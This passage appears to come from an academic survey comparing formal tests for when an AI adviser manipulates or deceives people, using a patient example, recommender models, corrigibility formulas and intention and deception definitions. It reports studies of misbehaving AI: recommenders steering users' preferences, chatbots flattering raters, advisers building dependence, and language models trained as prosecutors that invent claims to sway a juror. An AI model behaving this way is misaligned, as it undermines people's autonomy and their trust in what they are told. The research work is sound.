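If only the patient's values are delicate, both advisers still score 1 under the path-specific objective, because they change her belief about A but not how much she wants the treatment that suits her.

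The last row of the table splits her belief into one node for her fear of A and another for what she concludes from the evidence. Only the fear is delicate. When B suits her and the adviser tells the stories, the score is calculated as if she were as calm as she would have been had the adviser said nothing. The stories are weak evidence, so in this calculation she still picks A and the adviser scores 0. When the adviser shows her the test result, she picks B on the evidence and the adviser scores 1, so an optimal adviser now informs her.

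The objective separates the two advisers only because the designer had already ruled out fear as a route of influence, and it enforces that decision in training whether or not it is right. Suppose a patient understands an alarming test result but makes an appointment only because it worries her. With her fear held at its default level, the score is calculated as if she stayed at home, so the adviser gets no credit for informing her. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They add that designers must be able to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult with beliefs, and presumably with fear as well.

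A person's reliance on an adviser may be easier to observe than her fear. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. Reliance, ε, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each message m:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η(m) is how strongly message m builds it. The AI's reward is the person's approval, which rises with reliance. In each round, the AI can send the most helpful message or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more reliant.

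In Oberman's numerical example, reliance does not fade. Starting from zero reliance, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 at once and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. The AI discounts the future by 5% a round, so it needs 15 later rounds to make up the initial loss. If a memory reset wipes out the reliance after 15 rounds, the optimal AI never tries to build it, but it does if the session lasts 16. A cap on reliance does not remove the incentive if the AI can still build some. A cap also limits helpful influence, and a reset loses useful continuity.

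Resets have an advantage over marking belief as delicate, because an adviser that cannot benefit from dependence can still benefit from giving a good answer. But resets do not distinguish between the patient's two advisers, since each could do all their work in one conversation. In Oberman's model, a person either does what the message directs or does what she would have done anyway. The model cannot represent rational persuasion because it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. It also does not cover changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves to future work.

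### Whether an adviser must care what the listener concludes

An adviser whose path-specific objective treats belief as delicate has no incentive to influence what the principal concludes. This can seem like an advantage if one thinks an AI should provide relevant information and be indifferent to where it leads. People might still change their minds, but nobody would have chosen the information to push them in a particular direction.

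Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems with motivations loosely modelled on the human brain, thinks this proposal fits our intuitions about manipulation well but rejects it. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that an AI with such motivations cannot explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused, works out why and tries again differently. This is optimisation aimed at the listener's beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, it also affects what she wants. Byrnes expects people to need such explanations from advanced AI, especially about how to keep AI safe.

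The objection matters less when the message is simple. A clinic could require its adviser to show every patient her test result, and the adviser could follow that rule without any incentive to influence what she believes. But the rule works only because the clinic already knows what she needs to see. If an AI has discovered an unfamiliar argument, nobody can specify the explanation in advance, and the AI has no human explanation to copy. It has to adapt its explanation to what the listener has understood so far, and an objective that ignores her understanding gives it no reason to do so.

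Some replies to Byrnes's post accept this and try to limit what the AI may optimise. One commenter would let AI systems influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, and usually without the AI considering what people will do with those beliefs. For example, an AI could help its developers understand the issues when they write its rules, but it should not frame the discussion to get the rules it prefers. If it thought a rule was a mistake, it could leave an open note explaining why. The commenter concedes that this would make some explanations worse, and shares Byrnes's worry that an AI with strong goals of its own might gradually weaken these limits.

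Another commenter suggests that an AI should optimise for people fully understanding its evidence and arguments, but not for what they conclude. If someone understood an argument but dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to get around the prejudice.

This proposal rewards the adviser for the patient's understanding and, in the causal diagram, removes the path from her understanding through her choice to the adviser's score. The adviser then has an incentive to explain the test result but no incentive to influence which treatment she takes. It could still have an incentive to frighten her, depending on how the designer measures understanding. Suppose a clinic uses frightening stories to make her certain that treatment A is wrong for her, but only when it is wrong for her. If the designer measures the accuracy of her belief, frightening her earns the full reward. If she must instead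 explain why A is wrong for her, only an informed patient can do so, but someone must decide which explanations are good enough.

An AI could also be sincere and mistaken. Another commenter on Byrnes's post points out that a conspiracy theorist may work as hard as a good teacher to make people understand, and may feel the same way about it.

### Keeping beliefs and values apart

The AI researcher Max Harms replied to Byrnes that an AI may change people's plans but should leave their ultimate values alone. If someone is about to go shopping, the AI can tell her that the store is closed, but it should not change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Harms thinks of a planning mind as having a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a separate part that judges how desirable different outcomes are. News that the store is closed corrects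 her model without changing how she judges outcomes.

Byrnes had objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. After this reply, Byrnes conceded that the objection might be overstated, but still could not use the proposal because Byrnes had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal as abstract as protecting a person's ultimate values while letting their plans change.

The proposal would let an adviser teach. In the example as it stands, it would not stop the adviser from frightening the person being advised, because she changes her plan but still wants the same outcome. This assumes that fear changes her belief, but a designer could just as well model fear as a dislike of A.

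Suppose the stories leave her probability that A suits her at 0.6 but make taking A feel worse, which lowers its value to her by 0.3. Treatment A is now worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to her and treatment B is worth 0.4, so she picks B, as in the original example. If her values are delicate, the path-specific score is calculated without the new dislike. In that calculation she picks A, and the frightening adviser's expected score falls to 0.6. The same adviser scored 1 when the fear was modelled as a change in belief.

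Her choice of B fits both models. Asking how likely she thinks A is to suit her might help, but a frightened person may give a low number because she dislikes the treatment, or come to dislike it because she thinks it will fail. The stories about pigs raise the same difficulty. Harms counts them as changing how much the listener cares, but the listener might say that she had always cared about animals in pain and had not known how much pain pigs were in. In that case, the stories corrected her model of the world, as the news about the store did.

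## Comparing the principal with how she would have been without the adviser

If a test treats any change in a person as suspect, nobody has to decide whether the stories about pigs altered the listener's values or corrected her beliefs. The test measures how far the adviser moves her from a *baseline*, which is what she would have believed or valued under some default, such as the adviser staying silent. It counts that change against the adviser, whereas a path-specific objective uses a baseline only to calculate a score, so the adviser may still change her as a side effect.

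### Reward functions that change

The standard model of an agent that learns from rewards is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The probability of each possible next state depends on both, and a reward function scores the transition. A fixed reward function represents what the person wants, so the model cannot describe someone whose wants change.

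Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, an action can change both the world and the person:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

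Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which scores every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can say how her friends should treat her when she is drunk, and she may disagree once she is drunk.

The baseline comes from an inaction policy, $\pi_{noop}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that follow. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if this is true of every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it:

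$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

H is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

Carroll and colleagues describe this definition as broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting at random, and random actions change what the person wants. The system gains nothing from the change, so it has no instrumental control incentive, but every optimal policy still causes it. They chose the broader definition partly because Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender had shown how much preferences can drift without that incentive.

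The new definition is narrower in one respect, though. If treatment A suited every patient, silence would be an optimal policy, and a silent adviser would not depart from the baseline. The adviser would still have an instrumental control incentive on the patient's belief, because telling her the horror stories would lower its utility.

### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores each step without them at 10 and each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at 100 and each step without them at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original outlook.

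Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores each step | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |

The last row is *real-time reward*, the sum of the person's scores at each moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. With a horizon of two steps, exposure totals 0 and inaction totals 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

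Carroll and colleagues think recommenders that learn to maximise long-run engagement come close to using this objective, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. They also prove a more general result for settings with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

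Shortening the system's planning horizon would protect Bob but not everyone. Clickbait attracts more clicks at first but later leaves users disillusioned with the site, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it.

The scores show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption is contested. Either Bob could also misreport his scores to get the outcome he prefers. If the original Bob knew that the system would plan ten steps ahead, he could score exposure at −1,000 to prevent it. The conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and they would never settle on a final set.

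### The same mathematics with a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and once energetic, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the states, actions and probabilities. Yet many people who object to what the recommender does to Bob would welcome what the trainer does for Diana. If they are right about both, any objective that depends only on the mathematics gets one case wrong, because it must recommend influence in both or in neither. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may not be identifiable from the structure of the problem, which is the relabelling argument applied to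 changes in what people want.

The argument doesn't depend on Diana's case being clear-cut, and they don't claim that it is. The trainer may be paternalistic, and perhaps it should respect a tired person's wish for peace. A more serious reply is that if Bob and Diana differ in a morally important way, the model must have left that difference out, and a fuller model would include it. They accept this in principle but doubt that designers could get people to express everything relevant as rewards. The argument therefore applies to the models designers are likely to have, and leaves open whether a much richer model could separate the two cases.

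### Eight objectives

An objective for a person who changes has to specify which version of that person supplies the scores. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he would never try. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it.

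The table shows what each objective recommends when everyone starts with their original outlook and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Influence | Inaction |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Inaction | Influence |
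| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at that moment under inaction | Inaction | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but only policies that preserve the natural evolution are allowed | Inaction | Inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, looking one step ahead | Inaction | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
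| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Inaction | Inaction |

Objectives that make Diana more energetic also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and those that prevent Bob's change prevent Diana's too. A designer could use privileged reward to favour the original Bob and the energetic Diana, but would have to make that choice by hand in each case. This may be manageable for two examples, but a social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

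Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information. In Bob's case, final reward favours influence even with a horizon of one step, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he does the scoring.

### Judging by the original self

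Initial reward seems like an easy way to avoid manipulation, because a system whose score ignores every change in a person's preferences appears to have no incentive to change them.

Derek's case shows a problem with this comparison. His original self wants a poet's life, so the assistant pushes him into one. He then hates being a poet and would score each further step at −10, but the assistant ignores what he now says and keeps encouraging him because his original self would approve. The objective doesn't reward changing Derek's preferences. They change because living the life he wanted makes him dislike it.

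Initial reward can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers his old outlook, it will show him more until he loses it again. Measuring his preferences again later might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for conspiracy theories.

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system, so it allows for people changing their minds anyway. Carroll and colleagues put Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives in this group. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so for him the result is the same as under initial reward. Natural shifts reward also does not help people develop better preferences than they would have reached by themselves.

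### A recommender that stays near its baselines

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier tried to build a recommender around both of these baselines. They listed a few "safe shifts" that they trusted reasonably well and treated large departures from them as a warning, without claiming to know which changes in preferences are good.

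One safe shift was no shift, meaning the user kept her initial preferences. The other was how her preferences would change "naturally", ideally if she could see and take in all the available content with no recommender choosing for her. No such user exists, so a recommender that picks items at random served as a stand-in.

If u is a user's preferences and x an item, its value to her is the product $u^\top x$. The penalised recommender maximises the sum over time of

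$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\,u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\,\tilde{u}_t^\top x_t\right]$$

All three terms score $x_t$, the item she chooses at time t from what the recommender shows her. The first term scores it by her actual preferences at that time, the second by her initial preferences, and the third by $\tilde{u}_t$, the preferences she would have had if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

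To use this formula before deployment, designers must predict how an untested recommender would change people. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and an assumed rule of choice predicts her next choice from that estimate. Running the network forward with a new recommender simulates users whose preferences change as they interact with it.

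They tested the method on artificial users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Without the penalty, a long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their natural ones. It had gathered users into a region of the preference space where their choices were more predictable, which made the users easier to satisfy. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Training on the network's simulated users instead of the artificial ones gave similar scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

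The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to the baselines. This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended in this simulation, which the researchers designed so that a long-horizon system would benefit from shifting users' preferences. It is weaker evidence about whether users ended up with better preferences, since two of the three scores measure closeness to the baselines themselves. The random recommender was not neutral either, because users' preferences drifted under it too, towards a different part of the range.

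### Requiring every self to agree

Two of the eight objectives are Carroll and colleagues' own attempts to avoid these problems. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the natural evolution, and in most of their examples it permits only inaction. Their more ambitious proposal, *unambiguous desirability*, allows a system to influence someone if every self she could become would approve:

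$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy π when $R_\theta$ scores every step, and Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one for which any other passing policy that is better for one self is worse for another. Each of the other seven objectives can select a policy that leaves the person worse off, by the judgment of at least one of her selves, than if the system had never existed.

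The original Bob scores three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30, so he can veto the conspiracy theories. The tired Diana has the same veto over her trainer. Even selves who never come to exist can block a policy. Suppose the recommender could show Bob a documentary that debunks conspiracy theories and that he would enjoy. The conspiracy theorist he might have become would object, so the rule would forbid it.

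Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy left, and suggest that designers might then reconsider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran are harsher in *Constructive Alignment*, concluding that this kind of robustness makes alignment trivial unless one adds an account of which preference changes are acceptable.

The rule can also be too permissive. In an example from the appendix of Carroll and colleagues' paper, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule permits frightening him because every self he could become would rather he drank two units than one.

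The model does penalize anxiety, but only in the scores given by the selves who feel it, and they apply the same penalty to every policy. The penalty therefore cancels out when they compare frightening Charlie with leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They also note that their reward functions have no explicit way to score a change from one self to another, and that adding one might help to capture which influence is legitimate. The current functions can represent how much water Charlie wants to drink, but not that he would mind an AI scaring him into drinking it.

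### Penalising every change in values

Max Harms reached a related test while trying to define corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI or shut it down. Harms wanted a formula for an AI that gives its principal more power without manipulating her. He defines her power as how much better things turn out, by her values, when her actions reflect those values than when they reflect values picked at random.

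Harms could not find a formula that separates good changes in her values from bad ones. As a stopgap, Harms proposed penalising both:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)} - 1$$

V stands for the principal's values, and π₀ is a policy of doing nothing. Empowerment is the change in her power compared with π₀. The similarity term runs from 1, when the two distributions of values are identical, to 0, when they don't overlap. The score is 0 if the AI takes no power from her and leaves her values as they would have been. If similarity falls to 0.8, the score rises to 0.25, whether the AI brainwashed her or taught her the history of philosophy. Harms gave the philosophy lesson as an example of something the measure wrongly discourages, and later added a warning that the whole formalism has critical flaws.

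Byrnes raised the objection about plain facts against this penalty, and Harms defended the penalty in the reply about the closed store. Harms also worries that an AI could warp someone's values through a series of facts. Even if the penalty were limited to changes in ultimate values, it would still apply to a teacher whose honest lessons lead a student to care about different things.

Another objection, from a commenter on Harms's proposal, is that the baseline includes whatever other people would have done to the principal. Suppose a cult would recruit her if the AI did nothing. An AI that keeps her out of the cult is penalized for moving her values away from the baseline. Harms agreed, and added that in an extreme case the AI might manipulate her on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced her.

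To fix this, Harms suggests comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI paused briefly, say for a minute. An AI could then protect her from the cult, because a minute's pause would hardly affect her values. This would hold even if, over months, her values ended up far from where they would have gone without the AI. But the same test would also allow an AI to manipulate her slowly, through changes too small to matter in any one minute.

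### Allowing a limited amount of change

Another commenter suggested letting the AI exert an ordinary amount of influence for the task. If the principal asks it to teach her philosophy, it should neither prevent her from changing her mind nor steer her through carefully chosen framing. Harms found the idea promising but worried about how an AI might use that influence. It could, for instance, make a deal with a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that instills certain values in its principal.

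Kanwal and Tran's limits on preference change work in a similar way. At each time t they measure the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

This distance must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. A recommender that is equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right could leave her expected position unchanged and so use none of its budget.

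The baseline can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, which would allow the system to change students as much as good teaching normally does. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing preferences already encode harm, as in addiction or discrimination. An AI that helped someone out of an addiction would use up its budget for changing that person's preferences.

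Even inaction can be hard to define, because some systems have to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### The patient's departure from silence

For the patient, the obvious baseline is an adviser who stays silent. Her probability that A suits her is then 0.6, whether A or B suits her. In the version with two clinics, where the stories make her certain that A is wrong for her, both advisers leave that probability at 0.6 when A suits her and lower it to 0 when B does. Her average belief falls from 0.6 to 0.36 with either adviser. The whole distribution of her beliefs is the same in both clinics, so both advisers score the same on any measure of distance from silence.

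In the original version, the stories might move her belief only to 0.45. A penalty on departures from how she would have been without the adviser would then favour frightening her, as would a cap on changes to her belief.

Unambiguous desirability doesn't separate the advisers either. If each of her possible selves scores a treatment by whether it actually suits her, they all prefer either adviser to silence, because either one raises her expected utility from 0.6 to 1. If each self scores a treatment by her own beliefs, the patient who has heard nothing scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. When B is the right treatment, she vetoes any message that would lead her to take it, including the test result. Harms's penalty on changes in values doesn't apply to either adviser as long as fear changes only what she believes.

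A designer could instead use as the baseline what the patient would believe after talking to an honest doctor. (Using what she would conclude after ideal reflection raises questions about consent and approval.) The honest doctor would show her the test result, so the informing adviser would not depart from this baseline. When B suits her, the frightening adviser in the original version would leave her at 0.45 instead of 0, and the comparison would detect this. But the designer has to know what honest advice looks like before running the comparison. And in the two-clinic version, the frightening adviser's stories also take her to 0, so she believes what the honest doctor would have told her and both advisers pass.

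## Tests based on intention, false belief and truthful selection

One might object that the frightening adviser had a different aim from an honest doctor, even if both would leave the patient with the same belief. People judge deception by intention. A stranger who sends you down the wrong road has deceived you only if they did it on purpose.

### What an agent intends

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if he would have had no reason to act had the effect been going to happen anyway. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, he would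 still plant it. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

To make this precise, let a be the agent's action, REF(a) a *reference set* of other actions to compare it with, and O a set of variables. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \leq \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}\left[u(a', O_a)\right]$$

and no smaller set within O meets the same condition. The right-hand side is the value of the best alternative action if the variables in O still took the values that a would have given them. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects. Fixing both deaths would remove Louis's reason for planting the bomb, but so would fixing Rufus's alone.

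This definition identifies the variables an agent wants to affect. To identify the outcome it wants, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner choose the best one it considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that an agent may have no influence over the best outcome. Suppose a recommender does best when its user falls asleep with the app running, but cannot bring this about. Under the earlier definition, it still intends the user to fall asleep.

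Ward and colleagues instead define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy and $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables Y in the circumstances W if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

and no smaller Y or W would do. The subscript means that Y takes the values it would have had under π, but only in the circumstances W. In words, the alternative would have been just as good if it had been certain to produce those outcomes there.

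In the patient example, the alternative is silence, and always staying silent has an expected utility of 0.6. Suppose that whenever B suits her, she is guaranteed to hold the belief that the test result would give her. She then picks B without being told anything, and silence is worth 1, as much as informing her. So the informing adviser intentionally causes her belief when B suits her. If she is instead guaranteed to hold the belief that the stories would give her, silence is again worth 1, so the frightening adviser also intentionally causes her belief.

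A teacher and a con artist both intend to change what someone believes. The teacher would have no reason to give the lesson if her pupils were certain to understand continental drift without it, and the con artist would have no reason to lie if his victim were certain to believe in the shares anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive.

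### Means, side effects and alternatives

Once we have a full model, intention does help separate an adviser's means from its side effects. Suppose the model includes a node for the patient's fear, and an accurate test result frightens her. If she felt the same fear without seeing the result, she would still pick A, so the informing adviser causes her fear without intending it. With the frightening adviser, fear alone would lead her to pick B, so that adviser intends it. A penalty on departures from a baseline would count her fear in both cases.

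The distinction is an improvement, but it can fail when an effect has two sufficient causes. If the alarm alone would have made the patient pick B, the definition implies that the informing adviser intended the alarm too. And someone still has to decide which means are objectionable, since anti-smoking campaigns are also meant to frighten people.

Intention also depends on the alternatives a person has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If his alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents instead of her, he intends only to impress her.

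Suppose again that showing the patient the test result takes more time and trouble than telling her the stories. The frightening adviser intends to change her belief when its message is compared with silence, but only to save time and trouble when it is compared with showing her the result, since she would have picked B either way. The second comparison better captures what is wrong with the adviser, which had an honest way to help her and frightened her because it was easier. But the modeller can make that comparison only by already knowing that showing her the result is the proper alternative. If the two messages take the same time and trouble, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the frightening adviser intends nothing, because showing her the result is already just as good.

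### Testing for intention from outside

The definition depends on what the agent believes about the world, which is hard to inspect in an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the system always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it has something to gain.

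This test was tried on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another conversation, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

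The test worked less well in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed also gives it new information, which can change its behaviour for other reasons. These cases were single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

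A more reliable version would still not distinguish between the patient's advisers. If a tester told either adviser that the patient was already certain to choose B, that adviser would have no further reason to speak.

### Adding a false belief

On a standard philosophical account, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold true. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt put this in causal terms in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane and colleagues restate their definition, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

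1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief also has a behavioural definition. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

Sahbane and colleagues apply this to their game in which a weak agent defends in order to look strong. The agent earns 2 if its opponent does not attack and 1 for taking the action it prefers, which is retreating if it is weak. A weak agent that defends earns 2 because the opponent does not attack, while retreating would bring an attack and earn only 1. If the opponent were not going to attack either way, retreating would earn 3, so the agent defends in order to prevent the attack. The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong agent, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes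 the agent is strong. The agent does not share this belief, so all three conditions hold.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses a similar definition, on which a deceptive policy knowingly installs a false belief.

The deception test does better than the earlier ones because it compares the principal's beliefs with the truth. A path from message to belief doesn't show whether the belief is accurate. The adviser on commission has the same incentive to influence the patient's belief as the well-meaning advisers, but when treatment A is right for the patient, its stories leave her falsely believing that B is. The test fails this adviser and passes the informing one, and it would also pass a teacher whose pupils learn the truth.

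### When the speaker cannot tell

The third condition excuses honest mistakes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* shows how much this can matter for AI systems. Its experiments trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify invented claims. Another language model played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutors earned reward only for raising that probability.

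Against a juror who started at 0.1, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. The researchers then asked the models whether these claims were true, both in isolation and after replaying the trial up to the point where the prosecutor made them. As training went on, the models wrongly accepted more of the same invented claims as true. They also made more mistakes when put back in the prosecutor's role. The models therefore seem to have invented some claims because they failed to recognise them as false, rather than because they decided to mislead the juror.

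A test that relied on these answers could clear a model because training had made it worse at telling fact from invention. But under the behavioural definition of belief, a prosecutor that would make the same claim whether or not it was true does not count as believing it, whatever it answers when asked. This lack of belief meets the third condition.

The researchers also trained models to recognise their inventions. The models' accuracy became nearly perfect, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Penalising those strategies directly cut their number by just over half after 200 steps, without making the models much better at recognising inventions. A designer might therefore learn little about how to stop a model misleading people, even from a reliable test of what it knows.

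### Which belief is false

When B suits the patient, the frightening adviser leads her to believe that it does, which is true, so the adviser passes the test on that proposition. But the patient also believes that A is more dangerous than it is. Suppose φ is "A harms most people who take it". She acts as though she had observed φ, and if she had seen that A rarely harms anyone, she would have calmed down and picked A. The adviser knows that φ is false and intends her choice, so it deceives her about how dangerous A is.

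Both verdicts apply the definition correctly. The six-node model produces only the first, because it has no variable for how often A harms people. Whoever adds that variable must already have noticed that the stories mislead her about it. Noticing this is easier than deciding whether fear is a legitimate influence, since clinics keep records of how patients fare. But an adviser might create any number of false impressions, and the test checks only those that someone has included in the model.

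Some manipulation involves no false impression. Suppose the patient knows that the stories are unrepresentative and has seen the correct figures, but the stories still leave her too afraid to take A. Correcting her beliefs would not change her choice, so the adviser has not deceived her, but it has still influenced her through fear. A test based on false belief would also clear a doctor whose patient agrees to take a drug to avoid upsetting him, provided he really would be upset.

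The test can also miss changes in values, because a preference, such as one for a comfortable life over a long one, is neither true nor false. If an adviser changes the patient's preference by lying about what old age is like, the test can detect the lie. But if the adviser does so by repeating the same appeal every day for a year, there may be no false proposition to detect.

### True but selective statements

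*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines deception in a way that depends less on picking the right proposition. It defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. A message is deceptive if the sender expects it to leave the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would, so a true statement can be deceptive.

In the original example, when B suits the patient, the stories leave her further from the truth than the test result would, so they are deceptive even though every word is true. When A suits her, the informing adviser's silence is also deceptive by this definition, because it leaves her probability for A at 0.6 when showing her the result would have raised it to 1. Sobel distinguishes deception from *damage*, which occurs when another action would have led the listener to a better decision. Neither adviser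 does damage, because the patient always picks the right treatment.

The definition also depends on what else the adviser could have said. If its only options are to stay silent or to tell stories that make her certain A is wrong for her, the stories bring her as close to the truth as the adviser can, so the adviser passes.

Advisers with interests of their own have more reason to be selective. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" who is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but may leave facts out. A buyer who knows this can wonder what is missing. A rule against leaving anything out would not solve the problem, because a speaker who follows it can still choose what to investigate.

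### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report its full result.

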